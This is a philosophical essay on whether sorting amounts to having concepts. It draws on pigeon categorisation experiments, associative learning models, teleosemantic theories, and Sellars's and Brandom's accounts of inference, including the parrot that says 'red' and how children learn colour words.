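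*Concept Learning in Animals* (Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, 2008) concludes from a range of experiments that animals can acquire many kinds of concept. Here, this means that animals form several sorts of class, including classes based on relations and on relations between relations. The conclusion is clearly right in that thin sense of "concept". But it does not follow that a pigeon can think of one picture as the same as another in the way Sue can think that Dave is taller than Ben and infer something else from it.

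### A simple model of a pigeon

Edward Wasserman, who also worked on the breast-tissue experiments, later asked how complex a learner must be to sort as pigeons do. In *The Pigeon as a Machine* (2023), Brandon Turner and Wasserman trained pigeons to sort artificial patterns, such as discs with stripes of different widths and angles. On some of the simpler tasks, the birds improved from about 55 to 95 per cent correct, and on a harder one from about 55 to 68. A simple computer model that learned by association and error correction produced nearly the same results.

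Models of this kind have a connection from each feature of a pattern to each possible response. After every trial, they adjust the connections they have just used. A standard rule is

Δw = α(r − p)

where Δw is the change in each connection, p is the reward the model predicts (the sum of the connections from the features present), r is the reward it receives, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose that α is 0.1 and the model predicts a reward of 0.4. If the response brings food, which counts as 1, each connection goes up by 0.06. If it brings nothing, each goes down by 0.04. When the predictions are accurate, there is nothing left to learn. The model never needs a definition of the category.

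One test of this idea relies on the fact that the rule produces no learning when there is no error. *Mechanisms of object recognition* describes how Soto and Wasserman first taught pigeons to give different responses to objects from the same category, so that the birds had to learn about each picture separately. They then dropped half of the trials, leaving only pictures for which the correct response matched the category. The birds already knew how to respond to these pictures, so if they learn only from errors, they should learn little about what the members of a category have in common and do badly with new ones. The results supported this prediction. But Soto and Wasserman found a similar effect in college students, who presumably did have the concepts. Learning by association is therefore compatible with having concepts.

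Pigeons differ from people in other ways. In an experiment described in *Categorization*, some birds needed only one property, such as stripe width, to sort striped patterns, while others had to combine width and tilt. The pigeons learned both tasks equally fast, whereas people usually find the first kind easier, apparently because they can look for a rule and put it into words. *Focused and distributed* reports a study in which one feature always indicated a pattern's category and other features were less reliable. A model of the birds' choices suggested that they had spread their attention over several features, although studies of where pigeons peck suggest that they can focus on the relevant ones. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) concluded that pigeons probably reduce complicated pictures to a few visual features or dimensions.

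These results don't show that association explains everything a pigeon does. Turner and Wasserman used simple patterns, and a model that starts with a list of features doesn't explain how a bird extracts features from a photograph of a tree. The model's good fit also doesn't rule out other processes in the bird. But the model makes it hard to argue that pigeons must have concepts because they sort so well. If sorting in this way is enough, the model has concepts too, which is the first horn of the dilemma. If the model has none, any concepts the pigeon has must depend on something other than the sorting they share.

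### Learning, needs and consciousness

A pigeon has to learn to sort, whereas a record-changer can sort records when it leaves the factory. But Turner and Wasserman's model learns as well, so learning doesn't separate living things from machines. It is also unclear why it should matter how a sorter acquired its skill. If a pigeon hatched already able to sort slides of breast tissue, it would be strange to deny it a concept that we granted to a pigeon trained for 15 days.

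A pigeon also has needs. Levenson and colleagues kept their birds at 85 per cent of what they would weigh if they could eat freely, so the food pellets mattered to them. Nothing matters to a record-changer, which doesn't need records as a pigeon needs food. In one sense, then, things can go wrong for the pigeon itself, since it may peck a button and stay hungry.

A pigeon needs food, and whether a patient has cancer makes no difference to it. In the tests with new pictures, the birds got a pellet whichever button they pecked, because the experimenters did not want to teach them the answers. The experimenters still scored some choices as wrong, but the pigeons lost nothing by making them. If a bird made a mistake about the tissue in these tests, we can't explain the mistake as a failure to get what it needed.

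For Sellars, having a sensation is not yet classifying it, so being conscious of something is not enough to have a concept of it. A pigeon presumably has some experience when it looks at a purple slide, while the record changer has none when it detects the rim of a record, and many people would say this is the important difference between them. But a medical student looking down a microscope for the first time may be just as conscious of the purple blotches as the pathologist next to her, yet only the pathologist sees them as cancer. If the pigeon's experience is like the student's, it can be conscious of the blotches without having the concept it would need to classify them.

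### Functions without a designer

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed the more promising idea that states of living things can have functions nobody gave them. They used these functions to explain how an animal's states can represent things, and how they can misrepresent them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why this is difficult. Suppose a state represents whatever causes it. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has caused the state that cats usually cause, the state must represent "a cat or a small fox", and Joan was right. The same reasoning would make every mistake correct.

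A thing can fail to perform its function. On the usual account, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of that type did that caused natural selection to favour them, so a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. A record-changer's feeler also has a function, but only because somebody wanted to play records. We can't use functions of that kind to explain what thoughts are about, because the designer's desire is itself a thought about something. Natural selection involves no desires, so the usual account avoids this circularity.

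Dretske began with indication. Roughly, a state indicates that something is so if, under suitable background conditions, the state occurs only when that is so. Nothing can indicate a falsehood, because a state that occurs when there is no cat does not indicate a cat. But a state can have the *function* of indicating something and fail to do it. Dretske thought a state could acquire this function through an individual animal's learning as well as through natural selection.

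During training, some state of a pigeon's brain presumably tended to occur when malignant tissue was on the screen. Because pecking a certain button then brought food, the state came to control that peck and so, on Dretske's account, acquired the function of indicating malignant tissue. One benign picture gave the birds particular trouble. It showed tissue so densely packed with cells that, at low magnification, it could look like a sheet of cancer. On Dretske's account, a bird that chose "malignant" here was wrong by a standard that came from its own training. The same standard applies to the tests in which every peck brought food, because the state kept the function it had acquired.

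Millikan paid more attention to what uses a signal than to what causes it. As *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains, she distinguished the producer of a signal from its consumer, and held that the consumer's behaviour determines what the signal means. East African vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When a vervet hears the eagle call, it looks up and hides in the bushes. This helps it survive if there is an eagle about, so the call means that there is an eagle, and is false if there isn't one.

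Dretske and Millikan disagree about very simple cases. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In northern waters this leads them down, away from the oxygen near the surface, which would kill them. A bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims up and dies. Dretske doubted that this was misrepresentation, since the magnets' function may be only to indicate the direction of the field, which they still do correctly. He thought that an animal can misrepresent something only if it has several ways of detecting it and can learn new ones. On Millikan's account, the signal that leads the bacterium up is false because its swimming mechanism needs oxygen-free water.

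On both accounts, something can make mistakes without having an owner or a manufacturer, which the record-changer could not do. Dennett would cite his soft-drink machine to argue that this difference matters little. Even if he was wrong, two difficulties remain for anyone using functions to show that animals have concepts and machines do not.

If functions depend on history, Price's cat, which came into existence one second ago, has none. It could stalk a leaf just as an ordinary cat would, but it would not be mistaking the leaf for a mouse. Two cats alike in every cell would therefore differ in whether they could make a mistake. Some supporters of the theory accept this because they think what a state represents can depend on things outside the animal.

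The other difficulty is that if training can give a state in a pigeon's brain a function, because the state controls a response that has worked, it seems able to do the same for a connection in Turner and Wasserman's model. Somebody chose what would count as a reward for the model, but somebody also chose which pecks would bring the pigeon food. We could exclude the model by requiring that the function come from natural selection, or that a reward satisfy a real need. But then Dretske's explanation of the pigeon's mistake would depend on something that does not obviously make the pigeon a better candidate for having a concept.

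### Is error enough?

When a *Pogonomyrmex barbatus* ant has been dead for a day or more, the first worker to find the body usually touches it with her antennae and carries it to the refuse pile. Corpses give off oleic acid, and E. O. Wilson reported that workers will also carry off almost any otherwise inoffensive object that has this chemical on it, even a living nestmate.

By Millikan's standard, a worker ant that takes a living nestmate to the refuse pile has presumably made a mistake. The response exists because it removed corpses, which helps keep disease out of the nest. But Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, deny that the ants have a concept of death, and it is hard to disagree. Although the worker can be wrong, it treats a living nestmate that smells dead the same way as a corpse, even if the living ant struggles all the way to the refuse pile.

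Allen and Hauser distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. The ants can recognise dead nestmates, because in an ordinary nest the things that smell of oleic acid are the dead ones, but they don't recognise them as dead. Similarly, someone could learn to pick out a car engine's distributor by shape alone, without yet having the concept of a distributor. If he learned that distributors send current to the spark plugs, he could recognise one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a dummy with the usual shape. Allen and Hauser think Herrnstein's pigeons may be like the person who knows only the shape, although they don't deny that pigeons could have concepts.

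### Correcting one's own mistakes

People can change what they count as evidence. A doctor no longer assumes that someone without a pulse must be dead, because resuscitation sometimes works. Someone who has mistaken a drugged person for a corpse will be more careful next time. Allen and Hauser explain this by saying that people represent death separately from the signs they use to recognise it.

Colin Allen later turned this into an explicit test, in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). It is reasonable to say that an animal has a concept of X if it meets three conditions:

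1. It systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs.
2. It can detect some of its own errors in doing so.
3. It can learn to discriminate better as a result of detecting them.

Allen and Hauser had already described two experiments that might provide evidence of this kind. One relies on the fact that vervet mothers recognise their infants' distress calls. An experimenter would use a hidden loudspeaker to play a mother a recorded call from her infant, which had recently died. If she looked towards the speaker as usual, we would learn very little. If she began to search, she might think the infant was only missing. If she stopped responding within a few days, too quickly to have simply unlearned the habit, this could be a sign that she knew it was dead. But she might also have failed to hear the call, or have been busy with something else.

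The other experiment could work with many species. The experimenter drugs an animal so that it looks dead, and records how the others treat it before and after it wakes up. Later the experimenter drugs the same animal again, and then a different one. If the others become slower to treat both animals as corpses, they may have learned that looking dead is different from being dead. To check that they haven't simply stopped responding to bodies, we would also need to see how they behave when they have better evidence of death, such as having seen the animal die. Allen and Hauser offered these as thought experiments, and acknowledged serious ethical objections to carrying them out.

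### Is the test too easy?

The pigeons in the breast-tissue experiment seem to come close to passing Allen's test. When a bird chose the wrong button, no food came and the picture appeared again. Over 15 days the birds made fewer mistakes. If going without food counts as detecting an error, they meet all three conditions. But then so does Turner and Wasserman's model, which uses the difference between r and p as an error signal to sort better. In *Animal concepts* (1998), a comment on Millikan, Allen asked whether ordinary conditioning is already enough for simple concepts.

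Allen's explanation of the test suggests that a pigeon's response to a missing pellet should not count as detecting an error. He thought that the animal must compare its response with an internal standard that represents the world independently of what the animal is perceiving at the time. A pigeon that gets no pellet learns only that its peck brought no food. To detect an error in Allen's sense, it would have to discover that the tissue was not malignant. This is a much better condition, but the proposed experiments may not be able to test for it. Animals that had seen a motionless body get up might later respond less to motionless bodies simply because what usually happens next did not happen. They might also respond differently to a body if they had seen the animal die, because they had more cues.

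Researchers who study whether animals know when they are uncertain face a similar problem. They give an animal some very difficult trials and a way to decline them. An animal that declines the hard ones may be aware that it is unsure, or it may have learned to avoid certain stimuli. *Animal Metacognition* accepts that simple association could make animals appear to monitor their uncertainty in some of these experiments, but argues that it explains some important results poorly. Better experiments might therefore also distinguish real error detection from conditioning.

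Allen said that his conditions were neither necessary nor sufficient for having a concept. He compared them to finding a victim's blood on somebody's socks, which is good evidence of murder but not part of what murder is. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, objects that we already know what murder is but are still trying to decide what it would be for an animal to have a concept. Observation can show whether a monkey corrects its mistakes, but not whether that makes it reasonable to speak of concepts, which is a philosophical question. This seems right, since further experiments on vervets could not refute someone like Davidson, who thinks that even self-correction is not enough.

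Parellada nevertheless thinks that vervets give good reason to prefer Allen's account to Davidson's. Young vervets sometimes give the wrong alarm call but get better with age. Vervets also gradually stop paying attention to an individual that keeps raising false alarms. But a mother keeps calling even when she can see that her offspring has already spotted the predator, so vervets don't seem to keep track of what others know. Davidson would require them to have the idea of a belief that could be false, which he thinks they cannot have without language. Allen's account lets us say that they have a concept of an eagle but no beliefs about beliefs, which fits the observations well. Sellars himself later allowed that animals without language can represent things. However, the young vervets' improvement alone doesn't show that they detect their own mistakes, because the pigeons at the touchscreen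 improved too.

An animal might also find out that it was wrong without someone giving or withholding food, if it has two ways of recognising the same thing and they disagree. The vervet mother, for example, has seen her infant's body and now hears its call. Millikan suggested that people can check their concepts by looking for such contradictions. *Millikan's consistency testers and the cultural evolution of concepts* leaves open whether we have this capacity and how it would work.

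If animals have it too, they have something the ants and the record-changer lack. In a changer with a second feeler for hardness, the two feelers might trigger different movements of the arm, but that would not be a contradiction, since a disc can be both large and soft. The mother's two pieces of evidence conflict only if, for her, a dead infant cannot be calling. So besides two ways of recognising her infant, she needs some grasp of what being dead rules out.

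## The parrot that says "red"

Anyone who sees that a tomato is red also knows that it isn't green. In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom imagines a parrot that has no such knowledge. Its trainer has taught it to make the noise "That's red" only when it sees something red. If it makes this noise in just the circumstances in which a person would say the words, then the parrot and the person have the same reliable differential responsive disposition, and on the sorting view they both have the concept of red.

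Real parrots can do more. Pepperberg's parrot Alex named an object's colour, shape or material, depending on which he was asked about. The imaginary parrot has only one skill, which makes it easier to ask what else a person has. Brandom answers that the parrot does not understand its response. It does not treat "red" as following from "scarlet", as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green". We can learn from the noise that something in the room is red, much as we learn the temperature from a thermometer, but the parrot can't conclude anything from it.

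This answer comes from Sellars. Brandom (2006) reports in *Pragmatism Inferentialism and Modality* that Sellars dated his break with traditional empiricism to his time at Oxford in the 1930s, when he was trying to understand concepts such as necessity, causation and obligation. It is hard to see how anyone could get the concept of obligation from a sensation. Sellars decided that the main thing about a concept is its role in reasoning, not its supposed origin in experience. He later applied this idea to colours, where the empiricist's story looks most convincing.

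### The green tie that was blue

In section 14 of *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars tells a story about John, who sells neckties and has only ever looked at things in normal light. He says "This is red" or "That is green" as he goes through his stock, and everyone agrees with him. Then somebody invents electric lighting. John offers his neighbour Jim a green tie, but Jim takes him outside, and there the tie is blue. John wonders whether electricity changes the colour of ties, but admits that this would be odd. The next time someone in the shop asks what colour the tie is, his first impulse is to say "green", but he says "It is blue", which he has inferred rather than seen.

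Later John learns to say that the tie *looks* green. According to Sellars, when we say that John sees that the tie is green, we attribute to his experience the claim that it is green, and we endorse that claim. When we say that the tie looks green to him, we attribute the same claim to his experience without endorsing it. So nobody could build the concept of being green out of the concept of looking green, which many empiricists had hoped to do.

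In section 18 Sellars argues that having the concept of green involves being able to tell colours by looking, and that this involves knowing in what circumstances to look. In section 19 he uses this against the sorting view. He argues that responding to green objects with the sounds "This is green" whenever the light happens to be good is not enough for having the concept, because the person must also *know* that the conditions are suitable for judging colours.

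Taken literally, this seems too strict. Before the electric lights arrived, John may never have thought about lighting, but it would be strange to say that he had no concept of green. Still, he knew enough to cope when Jim challenged him. He knew that ties don't normally change colour when carried through a door, and he could see why it mattered what the tie looked like outside. A parrot in the shop would have gone on saying "green" indoors and "blue" outdoors, with no sign that anything needed explaining.

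A trainer could teach the parrot to respond to red things in daylight but keep quiet under electric light, which would be one more discrimination. If a friend tells John that the new street lamps make red things look brown, he can allow for this the first time he walks home under them, whereas the parrot would need more training. Perhaps knowing that the conditions are right means being able to use whatever information one gets about them, including information from other people. This reading makes Sellars's requirement easier to test, although it is not quite how he put it.

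John needs many other concepts to do this, such as those of daylight, lamps and a thing that keeps its colour while it moves. Sellars concluded that nobody can have the concept of green without "a whole battery of concepts". He recognised that this might seem to prevent people from forming any colour concept unless they already had some, because they have to notice what things are like, including their colours, to find out what the conditions are. He answered that people acquire habits of response piecemeal, over a long time, and that these habits amount to concepts only when enough of them are in place. A child could therefore learn to say "green" long before having the concept.

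Sellars added that, in an important sense, one has no concept of any observable property of physical objects unless one has the concepts of them all. This probably means that one needs enough of these concepts to know when looking will settle whether something is green, since someone who has never heard of mauve can still have the concept of green.

### What gives a report its authority

Sections 33 to 37 concern knowledge. A person who looks at a tie and says "This is green" doesn't infer it from anything, but we still take her word for it. Sellars wanted to explain where her authority comes from.

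Sellars began with an account that Price had criticised as the "thermometer view". On this account, saying "This is green" expresses knowledge if it comes from a tendency to say so when, and only when, one is looking at a green object in standard conditions. The parrot could meet this kind of condition for "red". Sellars thought the account had to overcome two problems.

One of Sellars's requirements is that a report must have authority, meaning that others can infer from it that something green is there. The parrot meets this requirement. Its owner, in the next room, can learn from its noise that someone has walked past in a red coat. The record-changer meets it too, since we can infer the size of a record from where the arm comes down.

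Sellars called the other hurdle the decisive one. The person who makes the report must *recognise* its authority. She has to know that when people like her say "This is green" in conditions like these, there is usually something green in front of them. To know this, she needs the concepts of green, of saying that something is green, and of standard conditions. The parrot doesn't know that it is reliable, although its owner does.

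This seems to lead to a regress. Jones could learn that his reports are reliable only by observing that they have often been right. But if every observation requires him to know already that he is reliable, he can never make the first one. Sellars replied that Jones must *now* know that there were green things in front of him on those earlier occasions, but he need not have known it *then*. People sometimes remember things they could not understand at the time. A woman may remember being ill as a small child, with spots all over her arms, and realise years later that she had measles. This reply stops the regress, but it relies heavily on memory, and hardly anyone can recall the occasions on which they learned to use the word "green".

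In this reply, Sellars introduced the phrase "the logical space of reasons" for the relations of justification in which a claim must stand to count as knowledge. He wrote that when we say someone knows something, we are placing their state in that space, where people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. The parrot cannot justify saying "red".

The argument about authority shows only that the parrot doesn't *know* that anything is red. It leaves open whether the parrot has the concept of red, because knowing that something is red requires more than thinking that it is. A man with poor colour vision may guess that a tie is red, aware that he is a bad judge of colour. He neither has nor claims authority, but he must be using the concept of red, because otherwise his guess could not be wrong. To show that the parrot doesn't even think that anything is red, Sellars needed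 the idea that concepts depend on inference.

### Labels and descriptions

Soon after writing the essay, Sellars argued that a word describes a thing, and does not merely label it, only because it places the thing in a space of implications. He meant this to apply even to the simplest words for things we can see and touch. Suppose a removal man sticks blue dots on some of the boxes in a house. A visitor could learn to pick out the boxes with dots, and even to say "dotty" whenever she saw one, without learning anything about what was in them. If she finds out that a dot means the box contains glass, the dot describes the box for her, because she can now conclude that the glass will break if she drops the box and that the box shouldn't go at the bottom of the pile.

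The implications of "red" are so familiar that we hardly notice them. From "This is scarlet" we can infer "This is red", and from that "This is coloured" and "This is not green all over". Sellars called these material inferences because what makes them good is the meaning of the words rather than their logical form. On his view, a parrot that cannot make any such inferences labels red things without describing them.

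Brandom combines these ideas in what he calls a two-ply account of observation. To observe that something is red, a creature needs a reliable disposition to respond to red things, which the parrot has. It also needs to be able to take up a position in "the game of giving and asking for reasons", by making a claim that can serve as a reason for other claims and for which others can ask reasons. The observer just looks at the tomato and says that it is red, without inferring it. But her statement is a claim about the tomato's colour only because some claims follow from it and others count against it.

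A person can have either ability without the other. In Brandom's example, the astronomers who first proposed the planet Pluto to explain irregularities in Neptune's orbit had a concept of it and could make inferences about it before anyone could see it. He also imagines that a trainer has taught him to sort broken pottery by calling Toltec pieces "ping" and Aztec pieces "pong". He would be as reliable as an archaeologist, but if he knew nothing about the Toltecs or the Aztecs, the words would be nonsense to him. His position would be much like that of Levenson's pigeons with their slides, except that he has plenty of other concepts. Having other concepts therefore doesn't turn a particular sorting skill into a concept.

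Brandom asks whether some sorting skills require the relevant concepts. He suspects they do, though he doesn't claim to have shown it. He finds it hard to imagine anyone learning to pick out cruel or courageous acts reliably while understanding nothing about cruelty or courage. If he is right, there are classes that no pigeon or parrot could learn to sort.

Nothing inside the record-changer settled whether it was responding to the rim, the feeler or the metal block, and the same problem seems to arise with people. The two-ply account has a good answer. Brandom describes a physicist who looks at a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails, and reports a mu meson. The particle causes a hooked trail, the trail causes an image on her retina, and the image leads to her report. She is reporting the particle and not the trail, because her report implies that the thing is far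 smaller than a finger, and calling something a hooked trail does not imply this.

Inference can also distinguish concepts that apply to the same things, such as Fodor's example of triangles and closed three-sided figures. A child who has just learned to recognise closed three-sided figures may have to count their angles before she concludes that they have three. What she can infer at once and what she has to find out are evidence of which concept she is using.

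### What about sensation?

Willem deVries thinks Brandom's account, which mentions only responsive dispositions and reasons, leaves out what it is like to see red. He points out in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness* (2011) that a piece of iron responds reliably to water without feeling anything. In *Brandom's Two-Ply Error*, deVries and Coates add that Sellars himself believed in a sensory element, which distinguishes an experience of the world from a mere thought about it.

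There are good reasons to include it. People sometimes seem to see a red ball where there isn't one, without being careless or jumping to a conclusion. deVries argues that the best explanation is a sensory state that red balls usually cause but that something else has caused this time. He also gives Sellars's example of a pink ice cube. We see its pinkness but not its coldness, even though we may know that it is cold.

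The omission also affects how Brandom understands John's tie. Brandom holds that someone who says "It looks green" is only withholding a claim, not making one. But deVries and Coates observe that people reason from how things look. For example, someone might say that an alley looks dangerous and suggest another way home. They are also right about Sellars, who wrote that in saying "X looks green to me now" he was reporting a fact about his experience.

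None of this gives the parrot a concept, since a parrot presumably has colour sensations already. Sensation may not be necessary for applying a concept either. deVries himself mentions blindsight, a condition in which people report correctly on things in front of them without consciously seeing them, which they could hardly do without concepts. His complaint counts against Brandom's account of seeing, but much less against the idea that a concept depends on its place in reasoning. If a machine could respond and reason but felt nothing, a follower of deVries could deny that it saw red things and still allow that it thought about them.

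### Wiring inferences into the record-changer

If the parrot lacks only inferences, perhaps we can supply them. Suppose an engineer connects the record-changer's metal block to a row of lamps. When a 12-inch record moves the block into place, a lamp marked "12-inch" comes on, and current from it lights two more, marked "not 10-inch" and "a disc". The engineer wires the other sizes in the same way and adds buttons so that the owner can light the "12-inch" lamp when there is no record on the spindle. The other two lamps still come on. So the machine can get from "12-inch" to "a disc" with no record present, rather as a person can draw conclusions from what somebody tells her.

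There is some truth in the view that these lamps mean something only to us. The engineer could replace the labels "12-inch", "10-inch" and "7-inch" with "red", "green" and "blue", and "a disc" with "coloured". Each colour rules out the other two, and all three imply "coloured", so the wiring would suit the new labels as well as the old ones. The pattern of links therefore can't determine whether the lamps stand for sizes or colours.

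This is not a problem for Brandom, because he also requires a responsive disposition, and the feeler responds to size. More links would also help. If "12-inch" led to "won't fit a 10-inch sleeve" and "nearly 38 inches round the edge", colour labels would no longer fit. But it is unclear how many links would be enough. For three sizes, the engineer needs nine links, six for what each size rules out and three leading to "a disc". For a hundred sizes, ruling out the other sizes would alone take 9,900 links. Anyone with enough wire could add them, and it is hard to believe that the machine would have no concept with 9,899 of these links and acquire one with the last.

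Sellars would not have accepted that any number of links of this kind amount to a concept. In section 29 he considers explaining concepts by associations between words and things, and between words and other words. This account describes the machine with lamps very well. He thought the account avoided the important mistake of assuming that people are aware of sorts of things before they have language, but he called it "impossibly crude and inadequate as an account of the simplest concept".

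How the machine responds when two links conflict may matter more than how many links it has. Suppose the engineer adds a scale that turns on the "10-inch" lamp whenever the disc is fairly light. If someone puts on a large cardboard disc, the feeler turns on "12-inch" and therefore "not 10-inch", while the scale turns on "10-inch". The labels contradict each other, but the circuits work normally and the machine carries on. The engineer could add a switch that stops the motor whenever this happens, so that the conflict at least affects what the machine does.

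A record collector would do more than stop. She would pick the disc up, see that it was cardboard, and give up the assumption that anything so light must be small. To match her, the machine would need links from a conflict back to whatever might have caused it, even for conflicts the engineer had never thought of. Sellars wrote that empirical knowledge is rational because it corrects itself and can put "any claim in jeopardy, though not *all* at once". A machine that could do that would no longer be much like a record-changer, and it would be far less obvious that it had no concepts. Sellars's argument so far does not rule out building one, and computer systems already produce inferences in text by the thousand.

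### Which inferences count?

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in the early 1990s that no list of links could be the right one. In 1940 a record collector would have inferred from "This is a 12-inch record" that it played for four or five minutes a side. By 1960 she would have expected more than twenty. If all her inferences belong to her concept, she had a different concept in 1960. She could not then have disagreed with her earlier self about 12-inch records, because they would have been talking about different things. And since no two people make exactly the same inferences, no two people would share any concept.

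The obvious reply is that only some inferences matter, such as the one from "12-inch record" to "disc". But this requires a principled way to separate inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that depend on what people believe about the world. Quine had given influential reasons to doubt that any such distinction exists, and Fodor and Lepore agreed with him. They also pointed out a gap in arguments like the one from the necktie shop. Even if nobody can have the concept of green without having *some* other concepts, there may be no particular one that everyone needs.

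Their other objection concerns how concepts combine, and recalls Fodor's night-flying bluebirds. Someone who understands "brown" and "cow" understands "brown cow". If she believes that brown cows are dangerous, she will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", though not from "brown" or "cow" alone. The inferences we make from the phrase therefore don't depend only on those we make from its parts. Fodor and Lepore concluded that, since meanings combine and inferential roles don't, meanings aren't inferential roles.

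Brandom has a good answer to the first objection. He is interested in what people are *committed* to by what they say, whether or not they realise it. If a jeweller and a child both say that a coin is copper, both are committed to the claim that it melts at about 1,085 °C, though only the jeweller may know this. Likewise, the collector can draw different conclusions in 1940 and 1960 while being answerable to the same facts about records. This explains how people can share a concept without sharing all their beliefs.

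It helps less with brown cows. If brown cows really were dangerous, anyone who called an animal a brown cow would be committed to its being dangerous, and this commitment still would not come from "brown" and "cow" separately. Someone who agrees with Sellars could say that a phrase's meaning depends on its parts together with the rest of the language. Fodor and Lepore would object that this makes it mysterious how people understand new phrases so easily. They have shown that it is very hard to say which inferences make up a concept. That is a serious problem for a theory of what concepts are, but it doesn't suggest that the parrot has the concept of red, because the parrot makes no inferences from "red".

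### Is inferring only more responding?

A trainer could teach the parrot some inferences. It might learn to say "coloured" when it hears "red", and to squawk when someone calls the same ball both "red" and "green". We might then object that Sellars and Brandom have not found anything beyond discrimination, because the parrot now discriminates between noises as well as between coloured things.

Brandom comes close to agreeing. He says that when people learn which moves to make from one sentence to another, they acquire further reliable differential responsive dispositions, with sentences as the stimuli as well as the responses. So learning to infer adds no new kind of behaviour. He argues that a person differs from the parrot because she undertakes a commitment when she makes a claim. Others can ask her what entitles her to it, treat it as a reason for claims of their own, and hold her to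 what follows from it. If she says that the ball is red and then that it is green all over, she owes it to her listeners to take one of the claims back.

This is a matter of what she ought to do, and we can't infer that from what she is disposed to do. People often fail to see what follows from their own words. If inferring were only a disposition to go from one sentence to the next, a person who regularly drew a bad conclusion would have a different disposition but would never be making a mistake. Sellars held in section 5 that trying to analyse facts about knowledge entirely into facts about behaviour or experience is the same kind of mistake as trying to define "good" in terms of what people happen to want or enjoy. On this view, we should not expect concepts to begin at a particular number of links.

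Brandom uses the example of signing a mortgage to make a similar point. The signer commits herself to paying a bank every month for thirty years. A bank will accept this commitment from a 22-year-old but not from a 17-year-old, even though some 17-year-olds understand mortgages better than some 22-year-olds. Somebody had to decide where to draw the line, so the bank isn't mistaken about when the ability to make promises begins. In the same way, he thinks, a community decides when a speaker has mastered enough of the inferences around "red" for it to treat her words as claims.

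The comparison works for borderline cases, but not for the parrot. Even if the law allowed it, a bank that gave a parrot a mortgage would be making some kind of mistake, because the parrot could not keep up the payments or even notice that it was behind. Brandom can accept this, since he requires a speaker to be good enough at anticipating and meeting her responsibilities before others hold her to them. But then the speaker must already have some of this ability, and the community decides only how much of it to require.

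The people who hold her responsible correct her, praise her and ignore her when she talks nonsense, all in response to what she says. If such responses are enough to create commitments, two machines that could reward and punish each other's noises might create them too. If the responses must come from people who already understand what a commitment is, then the trainer's understanding explains the pupil's, and we still need to know how the first trainers acquired theirs. Sellars and Brandom would probably answer that no individual had to come first, because a group could gradually come to treat one another's noises as right or wrong. Unlike the record-changer, such a group would have no owner or manufacturer to supply the standard. But its members would have to be able to do more than reward and punish, since the parrot's trainer already does that.

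## The child learning colour words, and where to draw the line

Adults teach a small child the word "red" much as Brandom's parrot is trained. They hold up a ball, say the word and look pleased when the child says it back. She could discriminate colours long before this, since babies a few months old respond differently to red and green. At that age she presumably had no more idea than the parrot that a red thing must be coloured. A few years later she can think that the ball is red, doubt it, and ask what colour it was before it faded.

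Everyone who has concepts has gone through this change, and it makes the second horn of the dilemma harder to defend. We can say that a parrot or a record-changer is a different kind of thing from us, but the child is the same creature throughout, with the same eyes and much the same ability to tell red from green. If she had no concept of red as a baby, she must have acquired it later, and anyone who rejects the sorting view should be able to say roughly how.

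### Firth on the child's first concept

The American philosopher Roderick Firth, defending his former teacher C. I. Lewis, thought that a child has a simple concept of red well before she has the adult one. As Klemick explains in *Sellars's Core Critique of C. I. Lewis*, Lewis held that all our knowledge of the world rests on "direct findings of sense". He analysed the belief that a thing is red as an endless series of predictions about the experiences one would have in various circumstances. For this analysis to work, people must be able to judge how things look without relying on judgements about how things are. But if Sellars was right about John and his tie, nobody can understand "looks green" without understanding "is green".

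In "Coherence, Certainty, and Epistemic Priority" (1964), Firth replied that this difficulty comes from confusing concepts with words. When a child first uses "red" consistently, he wrote, she applies it to whatever looks red to her, including white things seen through red glass. She says it exactly when an adult could truthfully say "That looks red to me now". Firth thought it reasonable to conclude that she is using "red" to express a primitive form of the adult's concept of *looking* red. She won't fully understand adults until she can distinguish things that are red from things that only look red, but she needn't lose the earlier concept when she does.

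Firth's account makes it easier to see how a child could start learning colour concepts. If a concept of green requires many others, it is hard to see which one she could learn first. On Firth's account, she begins with a simple concept of how things look and can use it to find out about lamps, daylight and tinted glass.

But Firth infers what the child means by "red" from when she says it, which is very close to the sorting view. Brandom's parrot would also say "red" when it saw white paper through red glass. If that is enough for a primitive concept of looking red, the parrot has one too. Klemick argues that Sellars's main target in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" was this mistake of supposing that "red" means the quality red chiefly because people say it in response to red things.

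Firth's description of how children learn is also a little too simple. Many children learn that "red" and "blue" are answers to "What colour is it?" before they can give the right answer. They have begun to connect the words with one another before they can use them to sort anything. This suggests that sorting need not come first, though it doesn't refute Firth, who was writing about children who already use a colour word consistently.

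Firth's account also could not extend from "red" to every other word. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, argues that the attempt by the British empiricists and many modern thinkers to build all concepts from a sensory vocabulary cannot succeed. She also complains that experiments on how people learn categories rarely explain the origin of the features they learn from. Turner and Wasserman's model of a pigeon, for example, simply started with a list of features.

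### Junior and the ur-concept

Sellars took Firth's paper as his starting point in "The Lever of Archimedes", the first of his 1977 Carus Lectures. He called the child Junior. He agreed that Junior has something simpler than the adult concept of red and called it an ur-concept, but he denied that it is a concept of how things look. Junior's ur-concept is of red as a kind of stuff, which comes in volumes and expanses. Junior uses the word "red" rather as we use "milk". Because he can't yet contrast being red with merely looking red, he has no concept of looking red either.

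Suppose someone shines a red lamp on a sheet of white paper and Junior says "red". He is right on Firth's account, because the paper does look red, but wrong on Sellars's, because there is no red stuff there. So whether we count his answer as correct depends on which concept we think he has. The coextension problem therefore arises for human beings too.

If Junior carries the paper to the window and looks for the red, he seems to have expected the paper to still be red there. A child who was thinking only about how the paper looked under the lamp would have no reason to look. But if Junior does expect this, he is already inferring from "red" what the paper will be like somewhere else. Evidence for Sellars's interpretation would therefore also be evidence that Junior was doing more than sorting.

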